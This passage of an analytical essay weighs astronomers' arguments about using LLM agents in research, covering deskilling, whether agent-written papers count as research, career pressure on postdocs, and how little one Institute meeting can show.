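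The Institute's founders had a similar purpose. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission & History* quotes a 1930 statement that commits its scholars to pushing beyond the limits of human knowledge and to training people who can "carry on". A professor who judges agents only by his own results leaves out the commitment to training.

Trotta also fears that scientists who rely on LLMs will think less well. His evidence comes from experiments on tasks outside science. In one, people who wrote essays with an LLM showed weaker neural connectivity and did worse on several measures. In others, LLMs suppressed creative thinking. He says only that similar effects seem plausible in scientific reasoning and coding. His caution is fair, because writing an essay for an experimenter is very different from spending years on a problem one cares about.

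His argument about purpose is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what counts as human knowledge. Cecilia Garraffo would say that a theory found by a machine and then understood by people counts. Trotta's worry applies mainly to results that nobody bothers to understand. A postdoctoral researcher could agree with him and still need a job next autumn. The argument is therefore best addressed to permanent professors, who can slow down with little risk to their careers.

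Natalie Hogg accepts agents for what she calls "grunt work", such as debugging, which she says they usually finish faster than she can. She objects to letting them write most or all of a paper that reports and discusses results. She takes her definition of research from the OECD's Frascati Manual, under which research must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. According to the manual, creativity requires human input, and she argues that interpretation does too. If an astronomer posted a single page containing only a measurement of how fast the universe is expanding and its error bars, nobody would accept it as a contribution to the literature.

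Hogg disagrees with people who say an agent's work still counts as research if a human supervises it. Hogg argues that an interpretation, unlike a calculation, has no right answer to check, and that anyone who questions an interpretation is already interpreting. So a supervisor who can judge the agent's interpretation should have done the interpreting herself, and one who can't judge it can't honestly take responsibility for it.

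The second half of the dilemma is convincing, but the first half isn't, because people often judge interpretations they didn't come up with. A professor who reads a student's draft, disagrees with half of it and signs the final version has taken responsibility for the paper, even though the student interpreted the data first. The bare measurement is also a doubtful example. Its readers would most miss an account of how the astronomer made it, and an agent could supply that. Governments use the manual to decide what to count in their statistics on research spending, so its definition can't settle whether a paper written by an agent adds to what astronomers know.

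Hogg's prediction about trust doesn't depend on her definition and, unlike the definition, can be tested. She expects papers that no human has interpreted to weaken the literature until astronomers stop believing it, a process she calls "deliteration". If astronomers keep citing and building on papers whose authors disclose heavy use of agents, and find no more errors in them than in other papers, she will have been too pessimistic.

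To relieve the pressure in the long term, she mainly wants temporary contracts for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to last at least four or five years, so that they have time to learn. Even the Institute gives most of its postdocs only three. On a five-year contract, the postdoctoral researcher who had 26 months before her next applications would have 50. That researcher would still compete with other applicants for the same number of jobs, so longer contracts would delay the competition without making it less intense.

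Peiris works at the same Cambridge institute as Natalie Hogg and agrees with her about papers that nobody fully understands. She distinguishes automating astrophysics, by building systems that do the science without people, from augmenting astrophysicists, by giving them better tools for their own thinking. Most of what the lead professor did falls between the two. He still chose the problems and checked the results in some way, but he had stopped looking at every change.

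Peiris blames the pressure on the reward for publishing many papers and on a job shortage that has nothing to do with AI. Since she was a student nearly three decades ago, doctoral places have increased dramatically while faculty jobs have not, so the field now trains far more people than it can employ. She thinks that without LLMs, postdoctoral researchers would be just as anxious as they were in 2019. She wants astronomers to count papers less in hiring and promotion.

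The biology writer Tim Requarth (2026) raises a similar concern in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, asking whether AI will only make the academic treadmill run faster. Rao (2026), of the Tata Institute in Mumbai, is more optimistic in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*. He starts from two assumptions that he admits are extreme, that astrophysicists have stopped doing astrophysics because they are busy writing papers, and that AI can write papers but can't do astrophysics. It follows that AI could write the papers and astrophysicists could return to astrophysics. The second assumption looks weak now that models solve unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Rao's hope also depends on universities not expecting more papers once they take less work to write.

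Peiris is probably right about where the pressure started. She is less convincing when she calls AI's contribution a risk "of degree, not of kind", because a difference of degree can decide what people do. In the contest for one post, a lone abstainer's chance of winning fell only a little when AI raised everyone else's output by a sixth, but almost disappeared when AI raised it tenfold. The rules were the same in both cases, but only the tenfold increase would force most people to adopt AI.

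She also writes as someone free to choose whether to use LLMs, saying she will set a tool aside if it stops helping her become a better scientist. Natalie Hogg, on a fixed-term contract, began using agents partly because she was afraid not to. Both may be describing their situations accurately, and the difference between them is what one would expect from Peiris's own account of the incentives. By the same account, pressure should be weak among permanent professors at the Institute, whose jobs no longer depend on how many papers they publish. If the lead professor did feel forced to keep up, hiring based on paper counts can't be the reason.

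### How much one meeting can show

The meeting attracted people who were interested in AI, so it is a bad guide to what elite researchers in general think. Suppose everyone there came from the School of Natural Sciences, and the ten or so people who raised their hands were the only ones in the school who gave agents access to their digital lives. They were a third of the room but would be less than a fifth of the school's 57 or so faculty and postdoctoral researchers. The true share could also be higher, since some heavy users may have been too busy to come and nobody counted the people who stayed away.

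There is also no comparison group. Testing whether elite researchers feel more pressure than others would require holding the same discussion somewhere like a small teaching college. A professor there who teaches four courses might be even keener on a tool that saves a day a week, but she might worry less about rivals at Princeton because she doesn't compete with them. Without such a comparison, an attitude that Kipping noticed among elite researchers could be one that most scientists share.

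All of this evidence comes from Kipping, who could report what people said but not why they said it. That matters more here than for most other questions about the meeting, because the competing explanations are about motives. A professor who feared losing a discovery and one who was delighted with his new tools could both have called the advantage too large to give up, and even a perfect recording of the meeting might not show which motive was behind the remark.

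If Kipping's account is accurate, this one case disproves the claim that only people with insecure jobs set the harms of AI aside, because at least one senior professor did so with very little at stake in his own career. Longer contracts and fairer hiring might free many postdoctoral researchers to refuse AI or use less of it, but they would not have changed the lead professor's answer.
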